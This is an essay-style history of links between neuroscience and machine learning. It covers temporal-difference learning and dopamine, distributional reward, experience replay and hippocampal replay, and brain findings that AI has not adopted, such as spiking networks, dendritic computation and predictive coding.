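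Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski explained all this with the TD error. In their model, a dopamine neuron receives signals about current reward and about changes in the predictions formed elsewhere in the brain. It adds these signals to get the error, which it broadcasts widely. A synapse that was active just before then changes in proportion to its activity times the error. This learning rule resembles Hebb's, but uses the error in place of the receiving cell's activity. Unlike backpropagation, it needs only one number for the whole network, which suits neurons whose fibers reach large parts of the brain.

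The 1997 paper added a simulation with two cues before the reward. It predicted that the response would move to the earliest reliable cue, and that firing would dip if the experimenter left out the second cue. The model assumed that after the light comes on, a different input becomes active at every moment, each with its own weight, like the "pause" in the example above. Schultz and colleagues admitted that virtually nothing was known about how the brain does this.

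One of their own results already fit that assumption poorly. When juice came half a second early, the neurons responded to it but showed no dip at the usual time. The simple model has a separate weight for each moment after the light, so it would still predict juice at the usual time and register its absence, whereas a brain that knows the juice has already come would not. Later versions of the theory dealt with this by giving the learner a better representation of where it is in the task.

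### From algorithm to brain

Eight years passed between Sutton's 1988 paper on the algorithm and the published 1996 model that matched it to the brain. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski had already presented a version of the model with Steven Quartz in a 1992 conference abstract, four years after Sutton's paper. Rejections accounted for part of the remaining delay; Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the paper was rejected seven times. Barto, James Houk and James Adams published a similar proposal in 1995.

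The lag from finding to model is negative here because the model came first. The first recordings in which the dopamine response moved from reward to cue date from 1990, two years after Sutton's paper and nine years after the 1981 model. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro at IBM described a backgammon program that learned by TD methods from games against itself, and later versions played close to the level of the best human players. The program did not draw on the monkey recordings. If a difficult game counts as a practical task, TD methods were working in practice by 1992.

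### How much came from animal psychology?

The conditioning experiments, unlike the recordings, came early enough to inspire the algorithm. But in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman argues that even their influence was fairly weak. He notes that Sutton and Barto tried to explain largely the same experiments in a 1981 paper and a 1990 chapter, but used the TD algorithm only in the chapter. He reasons that if the data had strongly inspired the algorithm, they should have found it in 1981. He thinks they found it later because they had spent the intervening years working out what problem a learning machine has to solve.

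The two models are closer than this argument suggests. Sutton counted the 1981 model among the TD methods. It already learned from changes in its output over time, but that output included the response to the reward itself. The cue gained strength when juice arrived and the output jumped, then lost strength when the juice ended and the output fell. The later algorithm fixes this by adding the reward once and taking differences only between predictions.

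That correction supports Gershman, though, because it follows from deciding what a prediction should equal. Once V is defined as total future reward, a line or two of algebra gives the formula for δ. Rat behavior doesn't specify that definition, which was already standard in the mathematics of control and planning.

The best objection to saying that the theory came from AI is that conditioning experiments first posed the problem. Blocking suggested that learning depends on an error, and secondary conditioning showed that one prediction can train another. Both ideas are close to the core of the temporal-difference (TD) algorithm. Schultz and colleagues say that data on animal learning originally inspired the algorithm, but they are describing other people's work. Sutton and Barto's own 1987 abstract is better evidence, and it presents the TD model as combining psychological and engineering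 constraints. In a companion chapter, Barto and colleagues (1990) hoped that comparing the two perspectives would help explain animal learning and lead to new procedures for practical tasks.

The algorithm drew on psychology rather than neuroscience, and it would very probably have appeared without research on animals. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had used a TD method in 1959 in a program that played checkers. For each pair of successive positions, the program adjusted its rating of the earlier one using the difference between the two ratings. Sutton calls this the earliest and best-known use of the idea, and he also lists a 1977 paper by Ian Witten on adaptive controllers. According to Sutton, nobody understood why such methods worked, partly because people had only studied them inside larger systems. Psychology seems to have shortened the path to an explanation, but work on games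 and control engineering could also have led to one.

### Distributions of reward

Ideas moved in the same direction again in the 2010s. In ordinary TD learning, the value of a situation is the average total future reward. A cue that always brings five drops of juice has the same value as one that brings none or ten with equal probability, although an animal might well care about the difference. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind built a program that learned the whole distribution of future reward. It divided the range of possible totals into 51 levels and learned a probability for each. On the Atari games DeepMind had used for its earlier agent, it scored well above programs that learned only averages. Mathematicians had studied the spread of future rewards since the 1970s.

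A group of simple learners can also represent a distribution if they differ in how much weight they give to good and bad surprises. Suppose a cue brings zero or ten drops with equal probability. A learner that weights both kinds of surprise equally settles on a prediction of 5 drops. One that gives good surprises three times the weight settles at 7.5, where bad surprises are three times as large as good ones and so balance them.

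| Learner | Weight of good and bad surprises | Settles at | Error when six drops arrive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | 1 and 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Neutral | 1 and 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Optimistic | 3 and 1 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

If dopamine neurons work this way, the same six drops should excite some neurons and inhibit others. In 2020 Dabney and colleagues, including Naoshige Uchida at Harvard, reported this pattern in mice that received drops of unpredictable size. The neurons differed in the drop size at which their response changed from a decrease to an increase. Those that switched at larger drops also tended to respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory requires. The group could also reconstruct the approximate distribution of rewards from the neurons' activity.

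In 1997 Schultz and colleagues described dopamine neurons as relatively homogeneous, and Uchida's own group emphasized their similarity in 2016. The differences were presumably there already, but few people had a reason to care about them until distributional learning offered a possible explanation for them. That explanation is not settled. In 2024 Heiko Schütt and colleagues showed that similar variety would arise if the neurons divided up the range of rewards to convey as much information as possible with few spikes, in which case the variety would not have to serve distributional learning.

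Two papers in *Nature* in 2025 added to the evidence. Adam Lowet and colleagues gave mice odors that predicted rewards with the same average but different spreads, and found that activity in the striatum, a main target of dopamine neurons, distinguished them. One type of striatal cell seemed to represent the better outcomes and another the worse. Margarida Sousa and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons differ in how they respond to both the size and the delay of a reward, so together they could represent how much reward is coming and when.

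A third *Nature* paper from 2025, by Paul Masset and colleagues, examined the discount γ. A learner with a discount of 0.9 gives the same value, 5.9, to ten drops in five steps and to about 6.6 drops in one step. A learner with a discount of 0.5 values the first offer at 0.3 and the second at 3.3. The delay can be worked out by comparing the two learners' values for an offer, but not from either value alone. The paper found that individual dopamine neurons in mice have different discounts, and that a neuron's discount in one task was related to its discount in another.

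| Idea | Algorithm or model | Evidence in the brain | Lag in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD error | 1988 | 1996 | 8 |
| Distribution of rewards | 2017 | 2020 | 3 |
| Several discounts | 2009 | 2025 | 16 |

The last model is the hardest to date. Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish proposed learners with many discount rates in 2009 to explain how animals trade off delay and reward, and William Fedus and colleagues at Google tested a related design on Atari games in 2019. Counting from 2019, the lag is six years. The three-year lag for distributions is a special case because Dabney worked on both the algorithm and the analysis of the recordings.

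### The challenge to prediction errors

Much of this history assumes that dopamine carries a prediction error. Recordings can show only that dopamine activity and prediction errors are correlated, so experimenters have also tried controlling the neurons directly. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues ran a blocking experiment, in which rats normally ignore a new cue added to one that already predicts a reward. When the researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons as the fully expected reward arrived, the rats did learn about the added cue, apparently because the artificial burst of dopamine had the same effect as a surprising reward.

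The most direct challenge appeared in *Science* in 2022. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues, working in Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, proposed that animals learn mainly by working backward from rewards. When a reward arrives, the animal checks which events precede rewards more often than chance would explain. If a bell comes before nine out of ten rewards but also before nine out of ten ordinary moments, it probably didn't cause the rewards. In this theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

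The two theories often predict the same thing, so Jeong and colleagues looked for cases where they differ. In one experiment, mice received drops of sugar water at random times with no cue. A prediction error should be largest at first and, if anything, shrink as the mice learn to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew with experience. In another experiment, the mice stopped licking after a cue that no longer brought reward, but the cue still triggered dopamine release.

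Lechen Qian and colleagues, including Uchida and Gershman, replied in 2025 with an experiment on extra rewards. Mice learned that an odor predicted water. When the experimenters added unsignaled water between trials, the odor triggered less dopamine release and the mice licked less after it. Neither decline occurred when a second odor signaled the extra water. The backward-looking theory predicts a decline in both cases, because the first odor now precedes a smaller share of all the rewards. TD learning explains the difference. Unsignaled water makes waiting between trials more valuable, so the first odor signals a smaller improvement. When a second odor signals the extra water, TD learning credits that water to the second odor.

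This explanation works only if the learner represents the time between trials in a suitable way. Critics can object that TD learning could fit almost any result if researchers have enough freedom to choose the representation. Qian and colleagues partly answered this objection by training artificial networks on the task with TD errors. The networks developed a suitable representation without the experimenters building it in.

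Another finding in mice, from 2022, favors the TD account. In the example above, the error moves gradually back from the juice to the light, through the pause between them. Earlier recordings had mostly shown the response to the reward fading while the response to the cue grew, with little activity in between. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues then observed the gradual backward shift in mice that were learning about a new odor. The lack of a visible shift in other recordings doesn't rule out TD learning, because TD methods that correct many earlier predictions at once can skip most of the intermediate steps.

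Namboodiri's group has continued to find results that the standard algorithm doesn't predict. In a study posted as a preprint in 2023 and published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026, Dennis Burke and colleagues compared mice that received cued rewards about one minute apart with mice that received them about ten minutes apart. The second group needed roughly a tenth as many rewards to learn, so both groups took a similar total time. A TD learner with a fixed learning rate would need about the same number of trials at either spacing. It could match the mice if its learning rate increased with the time between rewards, but Sutton's algorithm doesn't require that.

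In a 2024 review, Gershman, Uchida and others argue that prediction errors account for a large part of dopamine activity but not all of it. This middle position seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far. If the backward-looking theory turns out to be right, the agreement between Sutton's algorithm and the monkey recordings was partly a coincidence, and the brain uses a learning rule that engineers had not thought of. In that case, the time machine learning takes to adopt the rule should be counted from 2022.

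## Did hippocampal replay lead to experience replay?

Hippocampal replay probably did not lead to experience replay. In experience replay, a program stores records of past events and learns from them again. Long-Ji Lin, a computer science student at Carnegie Mellon University, published the method in 1991, three years before the best-known recordings of replay in the brain. He presented it as a way to avoid wasting data. Neuroscience may still have encouraged DeepMind to use the method in its Atari program two decades later.

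The common account is that neuroscience inspired experience replay. Hassabis and colleagues write that theories about the brain's memory systems "directly inspired" it, and they compare the Atari program's store of past events to "a very primitive hippocampus". Marblestone's essay in Asterisk likewise describes hippocampal replay as one of the templates for learning from memories. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and had studied the hippocampus as a neuroscientist, so his testimony deserves some weight. But he had not invented the method, which was 26 years old when he wrote about it.

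### Recordings from sleeping rats

In 1971 the British theorist David Marr proposed that the hippocampus quickly records the day's events and stores them temporarily, and that the cortex later sorts them into lasting categories, perhaps during sleep. Marr worked this out mathematically, without any recordings of a transfer from the hippocampus to the cortex.

Many cells in a rat's hippocampus are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In 1989, Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson recorded from pairs of place cells that fired in different spots, then let the rat spend time in one cell's spot while keeping it out of the other's. When the rat later slept, the cell that had been active fired more than the other. This result linked sleep activity to waking experience, but it didn't show that the brain was repeating an event, because a cell might simply stay excitable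 after heavy use.

Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton dealt with much of this problem in 1994 by recording from dozens of place cells at once. Their rats slept, ran around for food and slept again. Cells that fired together during the run, because they responded to overlapping locations, also tended to fire together in the sleep that followed, much more than in the sleep before the run. In 1996 William Skaggs and McNaughton reported that firing in the later sleep also preserved some of the order in which the cells had fired during the run.

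In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues found evidence that rats learn from this repetition. After rats trained in a maze, the researchers used electrical pulses to interrupt ripples in the rats' brains during sleep. Ripples are short bursts of hippocampal activity in which much of the replay occurs. These rats learned more slowly than others that received the same pulses at slightly different moments. The experiment supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because ripples may do more than carry replay.

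### Complementary learning systems

McNaughton also helped explain why a brain might need replay. In 1995 he, Jay McClelland and Randall O'Reilly published the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex learns slowly. They based this division on a weakness of artificial networks called catastrophic forgetting. When a network learns one thing after another, the new learning can overwrite the old.

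A unit with two inputs can show the problem. Suppose the first input is 1 for any bird, the second is 1 for a bird that swims, and the output should be 1 if the bird can fly. The unit has learned about robins, so its weights are 1 and 0. We then train it only on penguins, changing each active weight by half the error.

| Training | Weights | Output for robin | Output for penguin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
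| Robins only | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Then one penguin | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Then robins and penguins in turn | approach 1 and −1 | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |

Training a network on a single penguin corrects its answer for penguins but ruins its answer for robins. Alternating between the two birds eventually corrects both answers, but takes many more steps. McClelland and his co-authors found the same pattern in a larger network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They proposed that the hippocampus stores a new experience, such as the penguin, immediately and then replays it to the cortex, mixed with other experiences, until the cortex has slowly learned it.

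The recordings made this theory more plausible, but its central argument came from experiments on artificial networks. So ideas about forgetting had already moved from machine learning to neuroscience before DeepMind's researchers cited the theory to support their own program.

### Lin's method

Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, wanted to speed up reinforcement learning, including temporal-difference methods. The usual programs adjusted their networks once after each experience and then threw the experience away. Lin considered this wasteful because some experiences are rare, and others, such as those that damage a robot, are costly to obtain. His solution has four steps:

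1. Store each experience as a set of four items: the situation, the action, the next situation and the reward.
2. After each complete game, pick between 4 and 12 games from the latest 100, favoring recent ones.
3. Go through each chosen game from its last move to its first, and apply the ordinary learning rule as if the events were happening again.
4. Skip any action that the program would now be very unlikely to choose.

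One of the learning rules he used was Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation. It moves that value toward

r + γ × (value of the best action in the next situation)

where r is the reward and γ is the discount. The order of replay matters because each value depends on the one after it. Suppose a robot walks through rooms A, B and C and finds a reward of 1 when it leaves C. All values start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update replaces the old value completely.

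| Experience | Value in A | Value in B | Value in C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One walk | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One walk, then one backward replay | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Three walks, no replay | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Without replay, the robot learns about the reward only one room further back on each walk. With backward replay, it learns about the reward for all the rooms in a single pass, so it needs two fewer walks. Lin cites *Programming Robots Using Reinforcement Learning and Teaching*, his 1991 paper on a simulated robot, for the details of the backward procedure.

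Lin tested replay in a simulated world of 25 × 25 squares with obstacles, 15 pieces of food and four enemies. The program saw only its surroundings, lost energy with every move, and died if it starved or met an enemy. It practiced in 300 such worlds, and after every 20, Lin measured how much food it collected in 50 others. He repeated the experiment seven times, and each run took two days of computing. Replay made learning significantly faster, although programs without it had mostly caught up by the end. The best program also replayed two games that Lin had played himself to teach it. In a final test on 8,000 worlds, it collected all the food in 39.9% of them.

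Replay can also cause a program to learn the wrong thing. In Lin's example, an action brings a severe penalty 80% of the time and no penalty otherwise. If the program takes the action once without a penalty and replays that experience many times, it will learn that the action is safe. Replay also fails if the rules of the environment have changed since the program stored its experiences.

A year later, Lin's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks* (1993), described a second benefit of replay. A program that explores one part of its world for a long time may forget what it knew about another part, and replay lets it "mentally re-experience" the neglected part. This is a simple version of the reasoning behind complementary learning systems theory, which appeared two years later.

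### Lin's sources

The 1994 recordings and the 1995 theory came too late to inspire Lin. Marr's paper and the 1989 experiment came early enough, so the dates alone can't rule out an influence from hippocampal research, but Lin's citations make it unlikely. Lin's 1992 paper cites 30 works on reinforcement learning, neural networks, planning and robots, and none on the hippocampus or sleep. The cited work closest to neuroscience is the 1990 chapter by Barto, Sutton and Christopher Watkins, which appeared in a book on computational neuroscience but is about learning and decisions.

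Lin could have arrived at experience replay without biology, because engineers who trained networks on labeled examples already went through the same examples many times. LeCun's group, for instance, went through its zip-code digits 23 times. Lin did the same when he trained networks to predict the moves of the enemies in his simulation, saving past experiences in a queue and presenting them repeatedly. Experience replay extends this practice to a program that learns from reward.

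Dyna, a method Sutton published in 1990, is the closest to experience replay of those Lin discusses. A Dyna program learns a model of its world and practices on imagined events. Lin argued that experience replay achieves much the same thing because a collection of real experiences already works as a model. Hassabis and colleagues trace Dyna to the idea of "mental models" that the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943. Experience replay may therefore have a distant origin in psychology, but Craik's idea did not come from measuring the brain.

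### The Atari program

DeepMind's program learned to play video games from the screen pixels and the score. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) combined Q-learning with a convolutional network. Earlier work had found that this combination could become unstable. Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for adding experience replay.

Replay lets the program use each experience in several updates. The procedure draws 32 stored experiences for every new one, so on average the network trains on each about 32 times. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that learns from them in order trains on long runs of almost the same example. Drawing at random from the latest million frames breaks up these runs. The program's actions also determine its next training data. If it mostly moves left, nearly all its new data come from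 the left side of the screen, which can reinforce that tendency or make learning unstable. Training on a large store of older experience dampens this feedback.

The 2013 program beat all previous methods on six of seven games. In 2015 DeepMind published a version in *Nature* that played 49 games and had a second safeguard, called a target network. The target value in Q-learning depends on the network's own estimates, so every correction also shifts the target. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) explains, the target network is a copy of the main one that the program updates only every so many steps, which keeps the target fixed between updates.

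The *Nature* paper includes an ablation, an experiment that removes components to see what each contributed. These are the best average scores after relatively short training runs of 10 million frames:

| Game | Replay and target network | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 |
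| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, removing replay lowered the score by 97%, while removing the target network lowered it by only 24%. In Seaquest, a submarine game, removing the target network did slightly more harm than removing replay. Replay was clearly important, but these results measure the value of Lin's method and are not evidence of where the idea came from.

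### Source, encouragement or justification?

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues credited replay to Lin and explained it only as a solution to engineering problems. In their 2015 paper they called it biologically inspired, citing the theory of complementary learning systems and a review of hippocampal reactivation alongside Lin's thesis, and suggested that the hippocampus may carry out a similar process. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) went further in *From Pixels to Actions*, a blog post about the paper, and called replay "neurobiologically inspired".

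The two papers used the same basic method, but Dharshan Kumaran and Hassabis, who had both done research on the hippocampus, were authors in 2015 and not in 2013. This suggests that at least part of the biological explanation was a justification after the fact.

It is harder to rule out that neuroscience encouraged the team to use replay. Hassabis was running DeepMind while the first program was being developed, and he had long argued that AI should learn from neuroscience. Knowing that brains seem to do something similar could have made a 20-year-old method look more promising. But the team also had a good engineering precedent. One of its members, Martin Riedmiller, had published a method in 2005 that retrained a network on a whole set of stored experiences, and the team described it in their 2013 paper as perhaps the most similar earlier work. They would probably have tried replay even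 without encouragement from neuroscience.

Experience replay also resembles hippocampal replay only loosely. The Atari program picks single moments at random from a huge store, whereas the hippocampus replays short sequences, often in order and much faster than they happened.

| Finding in rats | Finding date | Years to Lin's model (1991) | Years to the Atari program (2013) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
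| Active cells fire more in later sleep | 1989 | 2 | 24 |
| Cells that fired together do so again in sleep | 1994 | −3 | 19 |

If playing video games counts as a practical task, 2013 is a reasonable date for when experience replay first worked in practice. The gaps of 19 and 24 years then look like delays in adopting the neuroscience findings, but the method came from Lin, so the relevant delay is the 22 years from Lin's model to 2013.

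### Choosing what to replay

In 2006, 15 years after Lin proposed replaying experiences in backward order, David Foster and Wilson reported that when rats paused after running along a track, their place cells replayed the run in reverse. They pointed out that reverse replay could help an animal evaluate a sequence of events, as reinforcement learning models do. A theory from engineering thus gave them a possible explanation for the reverse order, which would be strange if replay only stored memories.

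Researchers in both fields then asked which experiences are worth replaying. Mnih and colleagues had noted in 2013 that their program treated all stored moments as equally important, and suggested borrowing from prioritized sweeping, a planning method from 1993. In their 2015 *Nature* paper, they mentioned the same method and added that hippocampal replay seems to favor important events. So biology was at least part of the discussion before DeepMind's next step.

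In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind ranked experiences by the size of their prediction errors. The chance of replaying experience i is:

P(i) = pᵢᵃ / (p₁ᵃ + p₂ᵃ + …)

Here pᵢ is essentially the absolute size of the error, and the exponent a controls how strongly the program favors large errors. With errors of 4 and 1 and an exponent of 0.5, the program replays the first experience twice as often as the second. With an exponent of 0, it is equally likely to replay either one. Uneven sampling can cause the mistake that Lin had warned about, in which a program replays a lucky outcome so often that it treats it as typical. Schaul and colleagues therefore had the program make smaller corrections for experiences it replayed more often. Their program outperformed ordinary replay on 41 of 49 games.

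The program gives priority to surprising events, so an unexpected loss gets the same priority as an equally unexpected win, and a large reward that it fully predicted gets almost none. Hassabis and colleagues compare its result to evidence that rats replay rewarded events more often, but their description of the program as favoring highly rewarding events isn't quite right.

In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a more elaborate priority rule to explain the recordings. In their model, the best memory to replay is the one with the highest product of gain and need. Gain is how much replaying the memory would improve the animal's choices at a place, and need is how often the animal expects to be there. Suppose a rat expects to visit a dead end 0.1 times, and replay would add two drops of juice per visit. The product is 0.2. If the rat expects to visit a junction three times and replay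 would add half a drop per visit, the product is 1.5, so the model predicts that the rat will replay the junction first.

The rule accounts for both directions of replay. After an unexpected reward, gain is greatest at the place just before it, then at the place before that, so replay runs backward. Before a run, need is greatest for the places just ahead, so replay tends to run forward. But Anna Gillespie and colleagues reported in 2021 that replay before a choice did not predict where rats went next. It favored places that had been rewarding in the past and places the rats had not visited recently. The second preference fits Lin's idea of refreshing neglected knowledge better than it fits planning.

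### Replay in language models

Forgetting is a problem again in large language models. Retraining a model from scratch to add a new language or subject is expensive, but training it only on the new text makes it worse at what it learned before. A common remedy is to mix some of the old training text with the new.

In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues found that when both old and new text were in English, mixing in 5% old text was enough for their models to roughly match retraining on everything. For a change from English to German they used 25%. They also had to raise the learning rate again and then lower it, so replay alone didn't produce the result. In 2025 Istabrak Abbes and colleagues tested replay on models that learned several languages in turn, with 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in each. A little replay was a better use of compute than a larger model, but beyond a low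 rate, enlarging the model was better.

This practice resembles complementary learning systems more closely than the Atari program does, because it is meant to protect old knowledge while the network learns something new. The resemblance isn't good evidence of influence, since mixing old and new examples is the obvious response to forgetting in any network. A clearer case of influence is deep generative replay, which Hanul Shin and colleagues introduced in 2017. They wrote that the hippocampus had inspired them to train a second network to produce imitations of old data, so that the first could train on those instead of a stored copy. Developers of language models usually have the old text on disk and can reuse it.

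## Which long-known findings has machine learning not adopted?

Every finding covered so far led to a method that engineers use or once used. Histories of brain-inspired AI tend to cover only such cases, but engineers have also left many findings about the brain unused. Five of these make good test cases because researchers have tried hard to build them into learning systems or have argued in detail for doing so. They concern spike timing, computation in dendrites, learning without backpropagation, the separation of excitatory from inhibitory neurons, and innate teaching signals. As far as published designs show, no leading AI system of 2026 relies on any of them.

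### Spikes and their timing

Synapses are sensitive to the timing of individual spikes, which a unit that outputs a firing rate cannot represent. In 1997 Henry Markram and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected cells in slices of rat cortex. A synapse grew stronger when the receiving cell fired 10 milliseconds after the sending cell, and weaker when it fired 10 milliseconds before. A year later Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo found, in cultured neurons from the rat hippocampus, that the effect mostly vanished if the two spikes were more than about 20 milliseconds apart. Neuroscientists call this spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. It adds order to Hebb's idea, since an input gains strength only if it arrives early enough to help cause the spike. Here too a model preceded the experiments, with Wulfram Gerstner and colleagues publishing a similar rule in 1996.

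Most spiking networks use a simple unit that accumulates input and leaks:

U(t) = βU(t − 1) + I(t) − θS(t − 1)

U is the unit's voltage, I is its input and θ is the threshold. S is 1 when U reaches θ and 0 otherwise. A β below 1 makes the voltage leak away. With β = 0.5 and θ = 1, a steady input of 0.6 produces voltages of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so the unit spikes at the third step. A steady input of 0.4 never brings the voltage above 0.8, so the unit never spikes.

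STDP alone can train such units, but not very well. In 2015 Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook used it to train a network that classified 95% of handwritten digits correctly. Convolutional networks had reached about 99% on the same digits in 1998.

Spiking networks do better with backpropagation, although a spike, like the all-or-none unit of 1943, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Engineers get round this with a surrogate gradient. The unit spikes as usual on the forward pass, but on the backward pass the program uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. *SymbolicLight V1* (Liu, 2026) uses 1/(1 + 4a²) as this slope, where a is the distance between the voltage and the threshold. A unit at the threshold passes on the full error signal, one 0.5 away passes on half, and one far away passes on almost nothing.

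Liu trained a language model with 194 million weights this way, using spikes for some of its signals and continuous numbers for the rest. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *BiSpikCLM*, built one that uses only spikes for its signals and learned largely by imitating an ordinary language model. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, changed the architecture of Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model from Alibaba, then rounded its activity to whole numbers that a suitable chip could send as trains of spikes. None of the three models learned by STDP.

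| Spiking model | Weights | Measure | Spiking | Ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu | 0.2 billion | Perplexity | 8.90 | 8.27 |
| Guo and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Reasoning tests | 42.2% | 49.7% |
| Pan and colleagues | 5 billion | Eight general tests | 63.5% | 65.9% |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. OPT, the ordinary model in the second row, dates from 2022 and was trained on 180 billion tokens, while the spiking model was trained on only 10 billion. Part of the gap in perplexity may therefore come from the amount of training text.

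The result in the last row is close partly because so little of the model is spiking. Converting its activity to spikes lowered the result by only 0.4 percentage points, and the rest of the gap came from changes meant to help it process long texts faster. Pan and colleagues consider conventional spiking neurons poorly suited to large-scale training and removed most of their dynamics, which left something closer to a number format than to a model of a neuron.

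The main argument for spikes is that they save energy, because a chip designed for them does no work until a spike arrives. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, don't work that way. In Liu's model, about 90% of the sampled outputs of the spiking encoder were zero, but the GPU still did the arithmetic on the zeros. The model produced 22.8 tokens per second, compared with 91.5 for the ordinary model, and by a rough estimate used three times as much energy per token. Pan and colleagues simulated a circuit designed for their spikes, and it drew a little over half the power of a circuit for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. That result is encouraging, but they simulated only one operation and did not measure a finished machine running the model.

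### Computation in dendrites

An artificial unit combines all its inputs in a single sum. A neuron receives most of its inputs on dendrites, a tree of fine branches, and a branch can do some of the computing itself. Alden Spencer and Eric Kandel suggested in 1961 that small spikes start in the dendrites of hippocampal cells. In 2000, Jackie Schiller and colleagues showed in slices of rat cortex that enough simultaneous input to one thin branch sets off a spike confined to that branch. Such a neuron resembles a small two-layer network, in which each branch applies its own threshold and the cell body adds up the results.

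A single human neuron may be able to compute XOR, which no single threshold unit can do. Albert Gidon and colleagues reported in 2020 that some dendrites in the human cortex respond most strongly to inputs just above their threshold, and less to stronger ones. Either of two inputs alone can therefore excite such a dendrite, but both together excite it much less.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure how much computing one neuron does. In 2021 they trained artificial networks to predict the spikes of a detailed simulation of a rat cortical cell, millisecond by millisecond, and needed between five and eight layers. A network with one hidden layer was enough when they removed the simulated cell's NMDA receptors, which produce much of the nonlinear behavior in its branches.

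This result does not establish that a brain has far more computing power than a count of its neurons suggests, though people often cite it as evidence of that. The depth of one network that imitates the cell is only an upper limit on what the task requires. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated cell using a recurrent unit with fewer than ten thousand adjustable parameters. The complexity of a cell's response also does not show how much of that complexity the brain uses.

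In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) tested networks that copy the restricted wiring of dendrites. These networks outperformed ordinary ones on several image sets with significantly fewer parameters. As a hypothetical example, an ordinary layer of 100 units, each connected to all 784 pixels of a small image, has 78,400 weights. If each unit instead has 10 branches that receive 16 pixels apiece, the layer has 17,000 weights, with 16,000 on the branches and 1,000 between the branches and the cell bodies.

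Others have found smaller advantages. Han, Gorobets and Chen (2022), in *Parameter efficient dendritic-tree neurons outperform perceptrons*, report better accuracy on handwritten digits, but they also describe work by Ilenna Jones and Konrad Kording in which a single dendritic neuron only matched an ordinary network of similar size. All these tests used small images. Fewer weights also do not necessarily make a network faster, because GPUs are best at multiplying large, full tables of numbers, and a layer with most of its connections missing can take as long to run as a complete one.

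### Learning without backpropagation

Because of the weight transport problem, many researchers have looked for rules that change a synapse using only information available at that synapse. Predictive coding is among the most developed. It began as an explanation of a response in the visual cortex. In 1965 Hubel and Wiesel described cells that respond to a short line but respond weakly or not at all when the line extends beyond a certain length. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that higher areas predict the activity of lower ones, whose cells signal only the error in that prediction. Long lines are common in natural scenes and easy to predict, so they produce little error.

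The measurement does not prove the theory, because divisive normalization can explain the same response. A longer line also excites the neighboring cells whose activity divides the cell's own. The finding therefore dates from 1965 rather than 1999, which is the date of a model.

In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz turned predictive coding into a method for training networks on labeled examples:

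1. Run the network forward, so that each layer's activity is exactly what the layer below predicts.
2. Set the output to the correct answer, or nudge it in that direction.
3. Let the hidden layers settle into the activity that makes the sum of the squared mismatches as small as possible.
4. Change each weight in proportion to the mismatch on its receiving side and the activity on its sending side.

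In a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, with an input of 1 and both weights set to 1, the network outputs 1. The correct output is 2. When the output is held at 2, the hidden unit settles at 1.5, leaving a mismatch of 0.5 on each side. With a step size of 0.2, the first weight increases by 0.2 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.1, and the second by 0.2 × 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.15. The network's next output is 1.1 × 1.15, or about 1.27. Backpropagation with the same step size would increase both weights by 0.2, giving an output of 1.44.

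The weight changes in step 4 are local, but the usual version of step 3 still has to use the strength of each forward connection to send mismatches back to the layer below. So predictive coding removes only part of the biological objection to backpropagation.

The main practical obstacle was training deep networks. Signals faded or exploded from layer to layer, and settling became slower and less reliable. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) fixed the first problem by multiplying each layer's input by a constant that depends on the network's width and depth, but the settling problem remained. Networks of up to 128 layers trained this way reached about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and about 89% on small pictures of clothing. These easy tasks do not require 128 layers, so the experiment showed that such networks can be trained but not that they are useful. The paper also proves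 that in networks without nonlinear units, the method computes the same slopes as backpropagation when the layers are much wider than the network is deep.

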